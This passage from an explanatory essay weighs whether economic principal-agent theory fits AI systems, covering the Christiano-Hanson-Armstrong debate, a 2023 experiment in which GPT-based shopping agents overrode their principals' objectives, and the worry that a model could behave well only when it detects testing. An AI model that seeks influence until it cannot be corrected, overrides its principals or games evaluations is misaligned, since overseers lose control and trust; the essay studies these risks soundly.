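A developer responds to lost income much as other companies do. Researchers disagree about whether principal-agent theory also fits the AI model itself, and their best-known exchange dates from 2019.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observed that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. An AI system could learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Christiano feared that as such systems took over more of the economy, measured success would no longer reflect real benefit. He also feared that some systems would start to seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer correct them.

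The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives no support for such a disaster. It has found that agents are harder to control when their actions are hidden or their results depend more on luck, but not when they are more intelligent. Most models already assume agents who reason perfectly, and these agents usually extract only modest gains. Hanson thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI doubles the value of agents' work from 100 to 200 and the loss from 10 to 20, people end up with 180 instead of 90. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be better off with stupid ones.

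*And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong's response, points out that advisers have often overthrown child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, which punish flagrant betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if institutions or rivals can also restrain powerful AI systems. A reader of the essay noted that advisers have deposed adult rulers too, which weakens the examples. Showing that a gap in ability makes matters worse would require evidence that children lost their thrones more often.

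Christiano's scenario could also occur if AI systems did their jobs no worse than usual, took an ordinary share of the gains from each task, and built up influence over time. If total wealth doubled from 100 to 200 and people's part rose from 90 to 120, people would be richer but would control 60% of the wealth instead of 90%. Agency models measure what a principal loses on the task but don't cover what the agent later does with its gains.

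The existing models don't help much with other dangers either. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot represent a harmful action that nobody foresaw. Very few economic models have a principal who is less capable than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions also tend to change the results, so a finding about managers may not apply to machines. Competition could help, since rival agents limit what any one of them can extract, and copying an AI model costs much less than training another worker.

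*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more favourable to the theory, arguing that it fits AI agents that know more than their principals and pursue hidden goals. It notes that economists already had names for several kinds of deception that AI researchers have recently named. In a small 2023 experiment, which Steve Phelps and a co-author described in a comment on Hanson's post, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those models are long out of date, and one shopping task is little evidence of how large the losses would be elsewhere. The theory may well describe the problem correctly without predicting its size.

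Much of this dispute concerns how capable the agent is, not how many principals it has. The free-riding argument applies to users of an AI system however intelligent the system is, because it requires only that checking takes effort and that everyone shares the benefits. The sampling rule could fail if a model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves well only then. Drawing the sample at random from ordinary conversations, as Brazil's lottery did with municipalities, would make the check hard to anticipate, but no sample will reveal a fault that leaves no visible trace in the conversation.

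### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how drift changes with the number of users. Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. But this can't be attributed to any growth in Claude's users, because its models also changed over that year, and perhaps so did the kind of people who left ratings. The figures on Claude Code compare people with different amounts of experience, and the study of the software company involved one employer throughout.

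The effect of the number of users would be hard to test directly. Giving the same model to 1,000 people in one region and a million in another would reveal little, because the model would answer each person in the same way. Any effect would have to come through the developer's choices, such as which training data it used or how much it spent on looking for faults. Large and small developers also differ in money and skill, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of numbers. Researchers might learn more when a developer introduces one model in many countries at different times. They could check whether existing users encounter faults more or less often as newcomers arrive, and whether newcomers encounter more faults when they differ from existing users.
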